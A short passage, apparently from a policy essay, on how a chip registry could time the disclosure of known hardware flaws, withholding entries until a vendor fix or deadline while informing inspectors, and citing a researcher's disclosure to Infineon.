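Publishing each chip's status would also help smugglers find models with a known flaw. The registry could withhold a new entry until the vendor had released a fix or missed its deadline, while telling inspectors and the regulator's verifiers immediately. It should never need to publish the method of attack. Withholding the entry after the fix or deadline would mainly harm honest buyers and foreign regulators, because researchers usually publish their attacks anyway, as Roche did less than five months after contacting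 Infineon.
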